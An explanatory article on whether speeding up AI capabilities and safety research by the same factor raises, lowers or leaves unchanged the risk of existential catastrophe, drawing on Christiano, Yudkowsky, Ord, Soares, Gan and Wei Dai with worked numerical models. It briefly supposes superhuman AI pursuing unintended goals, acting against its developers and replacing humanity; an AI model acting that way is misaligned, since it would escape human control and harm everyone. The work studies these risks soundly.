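# Whether speeding up AI capabilities and safety research together is good or bad for the long-term future

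## What a uniform speed-up of AI would mean

Uniform acceleration of artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothetical in which AI capabilities research and AI safety research speed up by the same factor. Capabilities research extends what AI systems can do. Safety research tries to make AI systems do what people intend and to prevent them from causing catastrophe. Its main part, alignment research, deals with the goals that the systems pursue. Researchers who study the long-term future disagree about whether uniform acceleration would change the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The disagreement matters in practice because much ordinary computing work advances both kinds of research, and funders have to decide whether to support it.

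### Why the two kinds of research are in a race

The worry behind the debate is that people may build a system more capable than themselves, with goals different from the ones they meant to give it, and then be unable to stop it. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that the builder of a safe superhuman system has to solve two problems, how to make such a system and how to align it, while the builder of a dangerous one has to solve only the first. It therefore matters a great deal which problem is solved first. In a passage that the research group Convergence Analysis quotes, the AI risk researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon recommended that safety work outpace capability work, so that the first superhuman AI is a safe one.

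The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that divides its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) among paying customers, capability research and safety research. In the main scenario, the most advanced model without protection is about 57 times as dangerous as a regulator would tolerate, so safety research must halve the danger nearly six times. That would take at least 17 months even if the laboratory devoted all its compute to safety. Capability research at full speed needs 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top experts at virtually every cognitive task. At that speed, however, the laboratory gives half its compute to capabilities and only 5 percent to safety. The scenario rests on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says plainly that nobody has measured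 how much protection a month of safety research provides.

### A factor, a year, or the whole economy

People discussing "faster progress" often conflate changes that have different effects. Suppose that, on the present course, someone will be able to build superhuman AI in ten years and safety researchers will know how to make it safe in twelve. If a uniform speed-up doubled the pace of both, these times would fall to five and six years. The order would still be dangerous, but the gap would shrink from two years to one.

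An advance is a one-off shift that puts every kind of progress ahead by the same amount of time. With an advance of one year, two milestones due in years ten and twelve arrive in years nine and eleven, still two years apart. After the initial burst, progress continues at its old pace. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) compares this to setting civilisation's internal clock forward, with moral and social norms moving along with science and the economy.

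The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a book chapter of 2023, gives both ideas a mathematical form. Let v(t) be the value that humanity achieves per year at time t. An advance of d years replaces v(t) with v(t + d), which slides the curve to the left. A speed-up by a factor g replaces it with v(gt), which squeezes the curve. What either change is worth depends on whether humanity's end moves too:

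| | The end date stays fixed (the sun burns out) | The end date moves with progress (a fatal invention) |
|---|---|---|
| Advance of d years | gains d years at the final level of value, loses d years at today's level | loses d years at today's level |
| Speed-up by a factor g | gains if the final level is above the average level | loses a share 1 − 1/g of the whole future |

If the end date moves, a 1 percent speed-up therefore shortens the future by about ten years in every thousand, while a one-year advance shortens it by a single year, however long the future is. These calculations assume that life is on the whole worth living, and they compare one fixed course of history with another. Ord notes that an advance could be a gain instead of a loss if it also avoided the danger of the period it skips.

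He also doubts that lasting speed-ups are common. Someone who makes a breakthrough that was going to happen anyway has only brought it forward, which is an advance rather than a lasting speed-up. Much of what people call accelerating AI may be of this kind. For example, a laboratory that finds a technique six months before its rivals would have found it has made the discovery happen earlier, but may not have changed the pace of later work.

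The debate began in 2013 over a broader question, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, both researchers on AI risk, disagreed about whether faster economic growth was bad for AI safety. Growth speeds up biotechnology, weapons and schooling along with AI. Economists have studied this broad version more than the narrow one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, analyse what they call sector-neutral acceleration, a speed-up of technology in general. A uniform speed-up of AI alone would leave most of the world moving at its old pace, with people ageing at the same rate and elections held no sooner. An argument about growth may carry over to AI, but one has to check whether it depends on the rest of the world speeding up too.

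### What has to be equal

Strictly, a uniform speed-up means that every milestone in both AI capabilities and safety research arrives in the same fraction of the time it would otherwise have taken. Governments and companies can influence this only indirectly, by changing budgets, headcounts and tools, and equal changes in these would not necessarily speed up both fields equally.

Extra money for compute could favour capability research even if capability and safety research each kept the same share of the compute. In Gan's scenario, the speed of capability research rises with the square root of the compute it uses, while the speed of safety research depends on its share of the compute, not the total. Doubling a laboratory's compute without changing the shares therefore makes capability research about 1.4 times as fast but does not directly speed up safety research. This result follows from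 how Gan chose to write the equations, and real laboratories may behave differently.

Doubling the number of researchers in a small field and in a large one will not generally speed them up equally. More people can work on separate subproblems in parallel, as McAleese observes, but output per person may fall as a field grows, and later problems may be harder than early ones. Serial research, whose steps must follow one another, gains little from extra people.

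If all researchers could instead think twice as fast, even serial work would go faster if it consists of thinking, but experiments that wait on a machine would take just as long. So a person can consistently hold that doubling all results would be harmless, doubling all budgets would be dangerous, and doubling everyone's thinking speed would be good. Some of the disagreement comes from people answering different versions of the question.

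### How to count the danger

State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. For example, the longer the world goes without a defence against asteroids, the greater the chance that one strikes. Transition risk, also called step risk, comes from passing from one condition to another, and the standard example is building the first superhuman AI. Waiting adds to state risk but does not in itself add to transition risk, because the transition happens only once. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher of existential risk, drew the distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and McAleese uses it to contrast the dangers of AI with all the others.

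AI poses both state risks and transition risks. Gan counts a state risk for every month that a model of a given capability is in use, since the longer it runs, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Each advance to a stronger model adds a transition risk, because nobody yet knows that model's properties. In Gan's framework, transition risk depends on how far capabilities advance, not how fast. Slower development towards the same endpoint therefore adds months of state risk and leaves transition risk unchanged, except for any effect of safety research done in the extra time. Most of the dispute about pace is over how much that research would achieve.

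Researchers add up dangers of both kinds using the hazard rate, the chance of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. A hazard rate of 0.01 a month means roughly a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in the coming month. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over time, and the chance of survival is e to the power of minus this sum. In Gan's example, 0.01 a month for a year adds up to 0.12, so the chance of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because a catastrophe can happen only once. For the long-term future, the sum covers all time to come.

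A higher hazard rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean higher cumulative risk. Six months at 0.02 a month also add up to 0.12. Someone who shows that faster AI makes next year more dangerous must still say how it changes the risk in later years.

### Differential technological development

The usual contrast to speeding up everything is differential technological development, a term Bostrom (2002) introduced in *Existential Risks*. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Bostrom reasoned that banning a technology with large commercial potential probably won't stop everyone from developing it, but people can still influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. In biotechnology, for instance, he wanted vaccines, sensors and protective gear to come early and biological weapons as late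 as possible.

With the invented dates used above, differential development means bringing the safety solution forward from year twelve to year nine while superhuman AI stays at year ten. The solution then arrives before superhuman AI, which uniform acceleration can never achieve. Bostrom discussed the uniform case only in passing, in one sentence. He wrote that developments that advance offence and defence equally are "neutral from a security perspective", except when the work is done by countries one has reason to trust, and that they may still help against natural hazards.

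The principle can be hard to apply. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) gives the example of a shield against nuclear missiles, which can make a country less afraid to strike first even though it looks purely defensive. Whether to hasten AI is also disputed. Bostrom's paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth hastening, arguing that it would help against other risks such as nanotechnology, but Nielsen suspects that few people would put it on that list today. He also thinks the paper dismisses bans too quickly, since a ban can be worth having even if determined people can get around it.

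### Choices that come close to the hypothetical

Nobody can speed up all AI research at once, but some real decisions come close. Making better chips is the oldest example, since both capabilities and safety researchers run their experiments on them. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 27* sets out Bostrom's reasons, in his 2014 book, for thinking that better chips would still have an uneven effect and increase the danger from AI. Plentiful hardware lets builders rely more on brute force and understand less of what they are making. It also gives small, less careful projects a better chance, and makes an overhang more likely, meaning a stock of unused hardware that allows a sudden jump in capabilities later.

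General research tools come closer to producing a uniform speed-up. Much AI research is software engineering, as Gan points out, so a model that writes good code speeds up work on its successors. A safety researcher can use the same model to build tests for those successors.

Other research advances both capabilities and safety. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful and easier to control. McAleese expects progress in capabilities to help safety in this way, and also by making alignment experiments more useful, because the models in them will more closely resemble the ones that will eventually matter.

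Some current proposals to slow AI down include the reverse of this hypothetical. As Gan describes it, one option on the AI Futures Project's list is a pause during which all compute serves customers and none goes to capability or safety research. In terms of compute, this is a uniform slow-down. Gan compares it with a pause that moves the freed compute into safety research. This variant is suggested by the argument for using extra time on safety made by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Although it is called a pause, it is a form of differential development.

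### Three answers

Uniform acceleration could leave the risk of catastrophe unchanged, raise it, or lower it. The argument that it is neutral is that capabilities and safety research would reach their milestones in the same order as before. The argument that it is harmful is that some safety research, and the institutions that would have to act on it, cannot be hurried. The argument that it is helpful, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner make for technology in general, is that humanity would spend less time exposed to danger.

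## The case that speeding up everything changes nothing

In his 2013 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano wrote that "speeding up everything is neutral". If every process in the world ran 1 percent faster, the same events would happen in the same order, and people would meet each problem with the same knowledge and wealth, only earlier. Faster progress can therefore matter only through the processes it doesn't speed up, such as ageing and natural disasters. Christiano started from this premise and thought these exceptions made economic growth good on balance.

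Yudkowsky doubted that speeding up everything changes nothing, but his thought experiment fits the argument's premise. He imagined that the century from 1913 to 2013 had taken ten fewer years, so that the world reached its 2013 level of development in 2003, and asked whether that world would be better or worse placed to make AI safe. The two worlds are equally rich and differ only in the date, so anyone who thinks speed matters has to name something that the ten missing years would have changed.

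Christiano was talking about the whole economy, so his premise alone does not show that speeding up all AI research equally would be neutral. That conclusion also requires the much stronger assumption that nothing outside AI research affects how dangerous AI turns out to be, or at least nothing whose timing matters.

### Why the amount of safety work stays the same

Suppose the risk from superhuman AI depends only on how much safety work researchers have finished when capabilities reach a dangerous level. Suppose also that reaching that level takes C units of capabilities work, and that researchers do c units of capabilities work and s units of safety work a year. They reach the dangerous level after C/c years, having done s × C/c units of safety work. If both rates rise by a factor of k, they reach it after C/(kc) years, having done ks × C/(kc) units of safety work. The k cancels, leaving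 the same s × C/c units of safety work and therefore the same risk.

In the table below, the dangerous level is 100 units of capabilities work. The first row shows the starting case, and the second shows the speed of all research doubled.

| Capabilities work per year | Safety work per year | Years to the dangerous level | Safety work done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
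| 20 | 1.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 20 |

The amount of safety work done in time, shown in the last column, depends only on the ratio of the two rates. Doubling the rate of capabilities research alone halves it, and doubling the rate of safety research alone doubles it. Advancing both by one year also leaves it unchanged, because the world gets 10 units of capabilities work and 1 unit of safety work at once, and the remaining nine years supply the other 90 and 9.

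Even if the rates vary over time, speeding everything up doesn't change how much safety work is done by the time capabilities reach a given level. Suppose that a frightening accident at 60 units of capabilities work leads funders to triple the safety budget immediately, and that safety research triples with it. At the original speed, this happens in year six, and researchers finish 6 + 12 = 18 units of safety work by year ten. At double speed, the accident happens in year three, and they finish the same 18 units by year five.

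Speeding up everything can be neutral even if safety research makes no difference. In the 2013 debate, Christiano described a world with two approaches to AI, one that leads to a good outcome and one that leads to a bad one. If researchers pick between them blindly, their chance of picking the good one is the same at any speed.

The risk may still be high. If making superhuman AI safe takes 15 units of work, the worlds in the first two rows of the table both fail.

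### What the argument assumes

The cancellation depends on four assumptions, and the example shows what happens when each of them fails.

- No part of the protection comes from calendar-bound processes. If funders need a year to raise the budget after the accident, whatever the speed of research, the original world finishes 7 + 9 = 16 units of safety work and the doubled world only 8 + 6 = 14.
- Safety research has no serial limit. If one essential result takes eight years of serial work that nothing can shorten, it is ready in time when the dangerous level lies ten years off and too late when it lies five years off.
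- Both fields respond equally to whatever causes the speed-up. In the third row of the table, safety research speeds up by half while capabilities research doubles, and a quarter of the safety work is missing at the dangerous level.
- Risk does not depend on pace. Ten units of safety work have to protect as well after five hurried years as after ten calm ones. The danger also has to come from reaching the dangerous level and not from the time spent near it. In Gan's framework, where a model in use is a hazard every month, a faster passage would reduce that part of the risk.

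If the assumptions behind neutrality fail, speeding everything up could be harmful or helpful, depending on which one fails. Acceleration is harmful if legislatures are slow or research must be done in sequence, and helpful if there is a risk that accumulates each month. A speed-up also may not last. In 2023, Christiano himself gave weight to the possibility that faster progress now means slower progress later.

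Christiano (2014), in *On progress and prosperity*, considered the fourth assumption from another angle. A society's ability to handle a problem may depend on how wealthy it is when the problem arrives. If so, uniform acceleration makes no difference, because the society has the same wealth at the same stage of development. Acceleration could make a difference if the ability also depends on how fast the society is growing, for example because people behave more generously when their incomes are rising quickly. Christiano granted some evidence for such an effect but thought it too speculative to carry much weight. An approaching permanent stall in growth would have been a reason to value momentum for its own sake, but he saw no sign of one.

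### The charge of circularity

Christiano first devoted an essay to the argument in the year of the debate. *How useful is "Progress"?* (Christiano, 2013) argues that faster progress changes when humanity reaches its destination but not what that destination is, so it is of little use to anyone who isn't in a hurry. Readers found this hard to follow. In the discussion under his post *link blog on effective altruism*, one complained that Christiano seemed to assume that progress is worth about nothing and then to conclude the same thing.

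Christiano admitted that the argument felt like begging the question, but denied that it was, because he had assumed only something about how much the events of the coming year matter in themselves. He asked readers to consider how much they would value the change from today's world to tomorrow's. He then divided the effects of any action into moving the world further along its current path and pushing it onto a different one. For someone who adds up welfare across all people and doesn't care when they live, he expected the second effect to be much larger in almost every case. A new battery, for example, makes the world richer a little sooner and also shifts power between countries with and without lithium. On Christiano's view, a person who cares about the long-term future should judge the battery mainly by the shift in power.

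The derivation above assumes that only the amount of safety work done by the time AI reaches the dangerous level matters. Given that assumption, one line of algebra shows that uniform acceleration leaves the risk unchanged, but the algebra gives no independent evidence that the assumption is true. The derivation is still useful for locating disagreements, because anyone who expects uniform acceleration to raise or lower the risk must identify a process that does not speed up with the rest, or a danger that depends on speed.

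### Why past progress does not settle the question

Christiano's 2014 essay argues against an inference many people would make, that because two centuries of growth have made human life longer, safer and richer, more growth will presumably do the same. He agreed that growth had brought these benefits and thought most people underrate how much it has done for human welfare. He also found it unpleasant to argue against progress, and said the unpopularity of his view made him a little hesitant about it.

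He objected that the historical link between progress and welfare has a simple explanation. Better technology in a given year makes life better that year and helps people develop still better technology the next. This explains the whole link, but it gives no reason to think that faster progress improves the final outcome in the far future.

Growth must also end at some point. Christiano cited the economist Robin Hanson's calculation that if growth continued at a hundredth of today's rate for a hundredth of the sun's remaining life, every atom in the galaxy would have to be worth vastly more than all of modern society. Progress will therefore level off long before humanity ends, and most people who ever live may live after that point. How quickly their ancestors reached it would make little difference to them. Christiano wrote that if someone had magically replaced the world of 1800 with the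 world of 1900, the nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant and later history would have been the same, but a hundred years earlier.

He considered the objection that humanity might someday face a great danger and would be safer if it were more advanced by then. This would be a good reason for haste if the danger came on a fixed date. But he thought that people create almost everything that could permanently change humanity's prospects, so faster technology brings the dangers forward at nearly the same rate as the means of coping with them. He gave natural threats such as asteroids little weight because they are so rare. He also found it implausible that progress would stop in some particular year, such as 2100, with everything afterwards depending on the level reached by then. He thought that human actions would probably be what stopped progress, and that the stop would come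 sooner if people moved faster.

Christiano pointed out that his argument is not specific to AI and that he could have made it in 1500. The history since then is not evidence for his view over the optimistic one, or against it, because the two predict different things only after technology has stopped improving people's lives.

Christiano concluded that, in practice, the relative pace of different kinds of progress matters about ten times as much as the overall pace. He expected faster AI to greatly benefit people alive today. For the long-term future, he thought understanding where AI is heading was probably more important, because it could make a bad outcome less likely instead of just making the outcome come sooner.

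### What a year's delay costs

Even if speed has no effect on risk, arriving sooner might be worth something. On an impersonal view, which counts all lives equally whenever they are lived, delay matters only if it puts resources permanently out of reach. Stars burn out, and the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies beyond the range of any spacecraft, so a civilisation that sets out a year later will have somewhat fewer resources.

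Christiano (2013), in *Astronomical waste*, used the age of the universe to argue that this loss is at most about one part in ten billion a year. The universe is more than ten billion years old. If even a millionth of its usable resources had disappeared each year, practically none would remain, yet the sky is still full of stars. This argument doesn't rule out a faster process that begins only now, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if one began just as humanity became able to use the stars.

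Ord reached a similar figure using geometry. In his model, a civilisation leaving now could reach a sphere with a radius R of 16.7 billion light years. Each year of delay shortens the radius by about one light year. Since volume grows with the cube of the radius, the share lost is 3/R, or roughly one part in 5.6 billion. If the goal is to collect starlight before the stars burn out, the arrival time at each place also matters, and the share becomes 4/R. These results are about twice Christiano's limit, so his figure is accurate only to the nearest power of ten, which is enough for the argument.

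The estimate is more sensitive to other civilisations. Suppose civilisations arise independently, on average D light years apart, expand at close to the speed of light, and permanently keep whatever they reach first. Delaying by a year then loses about 3/D of the resources. If neighbours are a billion light years apart, the loss is about one part in 300 million. It would reach one part in a million only if they were as close as three million light years, slightly more than the distance to the Andromeda galaxy. Ord thinks humanity is more likely to be alone in the region it can affect.

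Because nobody knows which of these models is right, unlikely ones can account for most of the expected loss. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a year's delay would lose a millionth of all resources adds one part in a billion to the expected loss, ten times Christiano's figure. The total is still tiny next to the risks people discuss in connection with AI. If a year's delay lowered the chance of existential catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected benefit would be a million times that added loss.

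Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, applied the figure of one in ten billion to AI. He concluded that someone who cares only about the long-term future can ignore the direct benefit of getting AI a year sooner and should look at the indirect effects, such as how much safety research and policy get done before AI arrives. He thought these effects could favour either speed or delay, but that on balance they favoured delay.

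Critics have questioned the comparison that makes a small but certain benefit look negligible beside a change in existential risk. The comparison assumes that people today can change that risk in a way that lasts for billions of years. If the effects of safety research fade over time, as the effects of most human actions seem to, then safety research should also be judged by its nearer-term results. The loss from a catastrophe is also harder to estimate for AI than for an asteroid. An asteroid could leave the stars unused, but AI systems that had replaced humanity might use them, so the size of the loss would depend on how much their future was worth.

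These objections weaken the claim that safety work is vastly more important than speed. They weaken the neutrality argument less, because it depends only on the weaker claim that a slightly earlier start is worth a very small share of the future's value.

### Ord's reply

Ord objected to Christiano's reasoning, arguing that an advance can be valuable even if progress must level off. If the end date is fixed, an advance adds an extra year at the level where the curve of value over time flattens out, and if that level is very high, the year can be worth an enormous amount. If civilisation eventually spread to a billion billion worlds, each about as valuable as the Earth is now, one extra year would be worth more than the whole of human history so far.

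Ord agrees that the gain from advancing progress may still be small compared with the gain from reducing existential risk. The value of an advance depends on how good the final years are but not on how many there are, while the value of preventing an existential catastrophe depends on both. If the future lasts ten billion years at the high level, an extra year adds one part in ten billion, while lowering the risk of catastrophe by one in a million is worth 10,000 such years. Ord also thinks a small group could much more plausibly achieve that reduction in risk than move all of human progress ahead by a year. He concludes from Christiano's argument that reducing existential risk matters more than advancing progress, but not that progress is as likely to be bad as good.

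The share would be larger if the future were short. If humanity were certain to end on a fixed date 10,000 years from now, a one-year advance would add about one part in 10,000, as much as lowering the risk of catastrophe by a hundredth of a percentage point. But people would most likely be the cause of an end that soon, since natural extinction is rare. An advance would then bring the end forward too, cancelling the extra year.

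So Ord's reply refutes the claim that arriving sooner is worth nothing. If uniform acceleration had no effect on risk and the end date stayed fixed, a person with an impersonal view should want it. The reply doesn't affect the derivation about safety work, which concerns the chance of catastrophe rather than the value of survival.

The argument also gives little practical support for acceleration. In the doubling example, superhuman AI arrives five years early, which on Christiano's figure adds at most five parts in ten billion to the value of the future. If the doubling also raised or lowered the chance of existential catastrophe by one in a billion, that change would matter about twice as much as the early start. Nobody can claim to know that the four assumptions hold that exactly. For someone who takes the impersonal view, the case for or against uniform acceleration therefore depends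 almost entirely on how far, and in which direction, those assumptions fail.

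## The case that it does harm because some safety research cannot be hurried

The view that speeding up both kinds of research is neutral assumes, among other things, that safety research has no serial limit, meaning no steps that must be done one after another. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, argued that safety research does have such a limit and that capabilities research is much less constrained by one. FAI stands for friendly AI, his name for a superhuman AI whose goals are good for humanity. He could not recall anyone concerned with existential risk debating the question before.

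### Why unsafe AI gains more from extra hands

Yudkowsky thought economic growth would be good if the future held only steady technological progress. But he expected a race between friendly and unfriendly AI, and he thought unfriendly AI would most likely win because friendly AI requires a long chain of insights. Its builders need a theory of how a system can keep improving itself without changing its goals, and they may also fail to give it the right goals in the first place. This work resembles mathematics, where one result often has to wait for another. People can build an unfriendly AI without such a theory by combining pieces that many teams make at the same time. Yudkowsky also expected raw computing power to help them more than it helps people building friendly AI.

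Economic growth pays for more researchers and more computers. Both bring unfriendly AI closer, but they do little to speed up research in which each insight depends on the one before. Yudkowsky therefore preferred a world in which unfriendly AI is due in 2055 to one in which it is due in 2035. He anticipated the objection that growth also pays for safety research, produces more geniuses, and might hasten ways of making people more intelligent. He answered that all of these would also speed up work on unfriendly AI, and that counting only the benefits to safety can make growth look helpful.

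This argument would not apply if every milestone in safety research arrived in the same fraction of the time, because the chain of insights would take less time too. But Yudkowsky was describing what happens when both fields get more people and money.

Yudkowsky wanted to know whether a well-meaning person should take or avoid chances to speed up economic growth. He was himself reluctant to publish his ideas for doing so, such as a national network of electric self-driving cars. He did not propose slowing the economy, since any one person's effect would be tiny and many of the methods would be risky. One reader asked mockingly whether worlds with dumber politicians also have a better chance. Yudkowsky answered that they do, provided the politicians only slow growth or cut science funding and make no other relevant decision worse.

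Another reader objected that research is such a small part of the world economy that almost anything could outweigh economic growth's effect on it. For example, a cold war between the United States and China would slow growth but speed up research with military uses. Yudkowsky agreed. The objection weakens his case against economic growth more than it weakens the case against uniform acceleration, because uniform acceleration by definition acts on AI research directly.

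### Ten fewer years

Yudkowsky imagined a world that grew faster and reached its 2013 level of development in 2003. He thought that world would have had ten fewer years in which one idea could lead to the next. He chose this comparison to set aside the separate question of whether today's world would be wiser if it were poorer.

Christiano suggested that better education and public debate would help whoever has to decide whether to switch on a dangerous system. Yudkowsky replied that this decision comes at a particular level of scientific development, which a faster-growing world reaches after more parallel work and less serial work.

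Christiano saw an advantage in the same scenario. He argued that if everything became 1 percent more efficient while people aged at the usual rate, each person would get 1 percent more education in a lifetime. In the compressed century, a 40-year career would span about 44 years' worth of progress, so researchers would see more of their field develop before they retired and beginners replaced them.

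Katja Grace, a researcher who studies how AI may develop, granted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but argued that growth should make research less parallel. Unless the population also grows, a richer economy has roughly the same number of AI researchers, and each of them gets more done. Self-driving cars, for instance, free the hours people now spend in traffic. One person can then do in sequence what several people would otherwise have split. On this view, growth lets everyone do more before a given date, as if time had slowed down. Grace allowed that the argument would fail if growth sped up other things without speeding up people's ability to think and prepare.

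Her reply works better for the whole economy than for AI alone. A boom in one industry can draw people from others, so the number of AI researchers can multiply while the population stays the same. Some of the extra speed then comes from additional people, who cannot shorten work that has to be done one step after another.

### A model with 25 years that nobody can shorten

In 2022 Nate Soares, then Yudkowsky's colleague and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expressed the serial limit in numbers. He was answering researchers who say their work is good on balance because it advances alignment more than it advances capabilities.

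Suppose, he wrote, that aligning a superhuman AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can divide 900 of these into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. More realistically, it might take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years consist of four 25-year pieces. People can work on all four at once, but adding more people cannot shorten any of them, so alignment takes at least 25 years.

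Suppose superhuman AI is 26 years off and the serial research takes 25, which leaves one year to spare. A project that completes all 900 person-years of parallel work but brings AI two years closer would leave only 24 years for the serial research. Soares called such a trade "a death sentence". Measured only by the total amount of safety work, as in the derivation of neutrality, the project would be an enormous success.

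Soares's example shortens the time to AI by two years in return for parallel work. In his model, the effect of uniform acceleration depends on its source. Hiring more researchers would leave the 25 years unchanged, but if everyone thought faster, they would shrink along with the time to AI.

| Speed-up | Years until superhuman AI | Years of serial work, if the speed comes from more researchers | Years of serial work, if it comes from faster thinking |
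|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 percent | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| 10 percent | 23.6 | 25 | 22.7 |
| Double | 13 | 25 | 12.5 |

If the speed-up comes from adding researchers, 4 percent uses up the whole margin, and with anything more the serial work finishes too late. If it comes from faster thinking, the serial work is always ready in time, though doubling the speed cuts the margin from a year to six months. The speed-up is then neutral, as Christiano and Grace would expect. AI systems that do their own research might speed up the work in this second way.

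Suppose researchers spend half of the 25 years thinking and the other half waiting for things that faster thinking can't speed up. Doubling the speed of thought then cuts the serial work to 18.75 years, but AI arrives in 13. Faster thinking therefore makes the overall speedup neutral again only if it shortens nearly all of the serial work.

The model's result also depends heavily on when AI arrives. If AI is 40 years off, losing two years does no harm, and if it is 15 years off, the serial work will be late anyway. Since nobody knows the date, the harm from losing two years is the chance that the loss makes the serial work late. If AI were equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now, researchers would have a 62.5 percent chance of getting the 25 years they need. Bringing every date forward by two years would lower this to 57.5 percent. Doubling the speed of research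 by hiring would move the range to between 5 and 25 years from now, and the serial work would almost certainly be late.

Soares's conclusion also depends on capabilities research not having a similar bottleneck. One reader asked whether building superhuman AI might also involve long serial steps. If it does, neither hiring more people nor advancing only the parallel parts of both fields will bring it much closer. The same reader guessed that Soares expects few such steps to remain, because developers may be able to build it by scaling up and adjusting current methods.

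AI could also speed up safety research more than capabilities research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* describes a scenario in which progress in capabilities depends mostly on huge increases in computing power. In that scenario, AI systems supply extra research labour that does little for capabilities but solves important safety problems within a year.

Another reader pointed out that giving priority to serial work assumes that someone assigns researchers to the right problems. In the model, somebody works on each of the four chunks every year. If nobody has started on one of them, or if people are pursuing the wrong idea, another year of delay adds less than a year of useful serial research.

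### Which safety research is serial

Soares supported the 25 years with a rule of thumb and some history, not a measurement. Observing how present systems behave is mostly parallel work, because many people can do it at once. For example, if builders made a mind that people could partly understand, many researchers could study what it was thinking. Work that requires new concepts or theory is mostly serial, and he thought researchers would need a lot of it before anyone could reliably point a powerful system at a chosen goal.

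Soares's examples were Einstein's general theory of relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. He doubted that anyone could produce such work without withdrawing for some years to rethink the basic ideas. He also thought that technical fields often grow up around concepts that are slightly wrong. Students learn the tools from their teachers, and some are young enough to find a different approach. He quoted the physicist Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths become accepted because their opponents die and a new generation grows up with them. If alignment needed three such generational changes, five years would not be enough however many people joined, and Soares thought even 25 years would be fast.

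This account of progress conflicts with that of Christiano and Grace, who count it as a gain when experienced researchers get more done before beginners replace them. If Planck was right, the arrival of beginners is part of how a field corrects itself, and a faster world would reach superhuman AI after fewer generations of researchers. Faster thinking would not help much, since people would still take as long to grow up.

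The serial limit is also a reason to doubt the common hope that a surge of alignment work in the last years before superhuman AI will be enough. Soares imagined a capabilities researcher who says that talent and money will pour into alignment once everyone can see a dangerous system, so that even a few years will contain an enormous amount of work. He answered that such a surge would add researchers without adding years. *Why I expect successful narrow alignment* expresses a similar hope, that people will invest heavily in alignment if it clearly becomes a serious problem. A reader replied that this assumes the work is highly parallel. If it is serial, more work now could bring the whole schedule forward, which a larger effort later could not do.

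In a later post, Soares wrote that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", meaning that adding skilled people to a team does little to shorten the time it needs. Each strong researcher tends to have their own vision, and few can carry someone else's forward. Others have noticed that a lead researcher's intuitions are hard to share. If Soares is right, doubling the number of alignment researchers produces more separate attempts. This raises the chance that one of them is on the right track but does not make any of them much faster. The claim rests on his impression of a small field that had not yet agreed on its basic concepts, and it may not hold once researchers have a shared plan.

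One critic observed that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theoretical science, where work is unusually serial. Engineering is much easier to divide, as the rapid technical progress of wartime shows. A defender of Soares replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle what solving it would involve. Once someone has worked that out, many engineers could help at the same time. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much serial work remains before the problem can be divided. People should expect acceleration to do little harm in this way if they think present methods need only refinement, or if they would settle for practical methods that align the next few generations of systems without a complete theory.

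A different objection is that safety research cannot get far ahead of capabilities research. One AI researcher compared alignment to the safety of nuclear fusion, which nobody can study separately from how a fusion reactor would work. Research on the inner workings of neural networks provides some support for this, because people can interpret much of what a large network has learned from photographs but little of what a small one has learned from images of handwritten digits. If some of the serial steps have to wait for better systems, faster capabilities research lets those steps happen sooner and shortens part of the supposedly fixed 25 years. But researchers would still need time between the arrival of a system worth studying and the arrival of a dangerous one, and a uniform speed-up shortens that interval.

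### Less time for something to change

A shorter deadline can do harm even if all safety research can run in parallel, as the computer engineer Wei Dai argued in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. He supposed that unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and that researchers currently do 10 units a year on unfriendly AI and 1 on friendly AI.

With no economic growth, unfriendly AI is 100 years away. If the economy instead grows by 5 percent a year and both rates of work grow with it, people have done 200 × (e^(0.05T) − 1) units of work towards unfriendly AI after T years. This reaches 1,000 when e^(0.05T) equals 6, which takes about 36 years (Wei Dai put it at about 35). Safety researchers do a tenth as much work, so by the deadline they have done 100 units in both worlds, as the neutrality argument predicts. That is far short of 2,000.

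To succeed, the world would have to do twice as much safety work as capabilities work, but it now does only a tenth as much. Wei Dai's ten-to-one ratio was only an illustration, and the imbalance in headcount may have been much worse. An older estimate in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* was about 300 capabilities researchers for every researcher working on AGI safety. At either ratio, survival depends on a large change, such as a sudden shift of effort towards safety. The slow world has 100 years for this to happen and the fast world has 36. If the chance of such a change were 2 percent a year, the probability of it happening in time would be 87 percent in the slow world and 52 percent in the fast one.

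Wei Dai granted that growth might raise the yearly chance, but he doubted that the increase would be large enough. The chance would have to nearly triple, on average, to make up for the lost years. It would do so if it rose in proportion to the amount of research, because both worlds do the same total amount of research before the deadline. Speed would then be neutral again. His argument therefore applies to changes that faster research would not bring sooner. One example is raising a generation of more intelligent people, which a reader of Soares's post estimated would take about 30 years.

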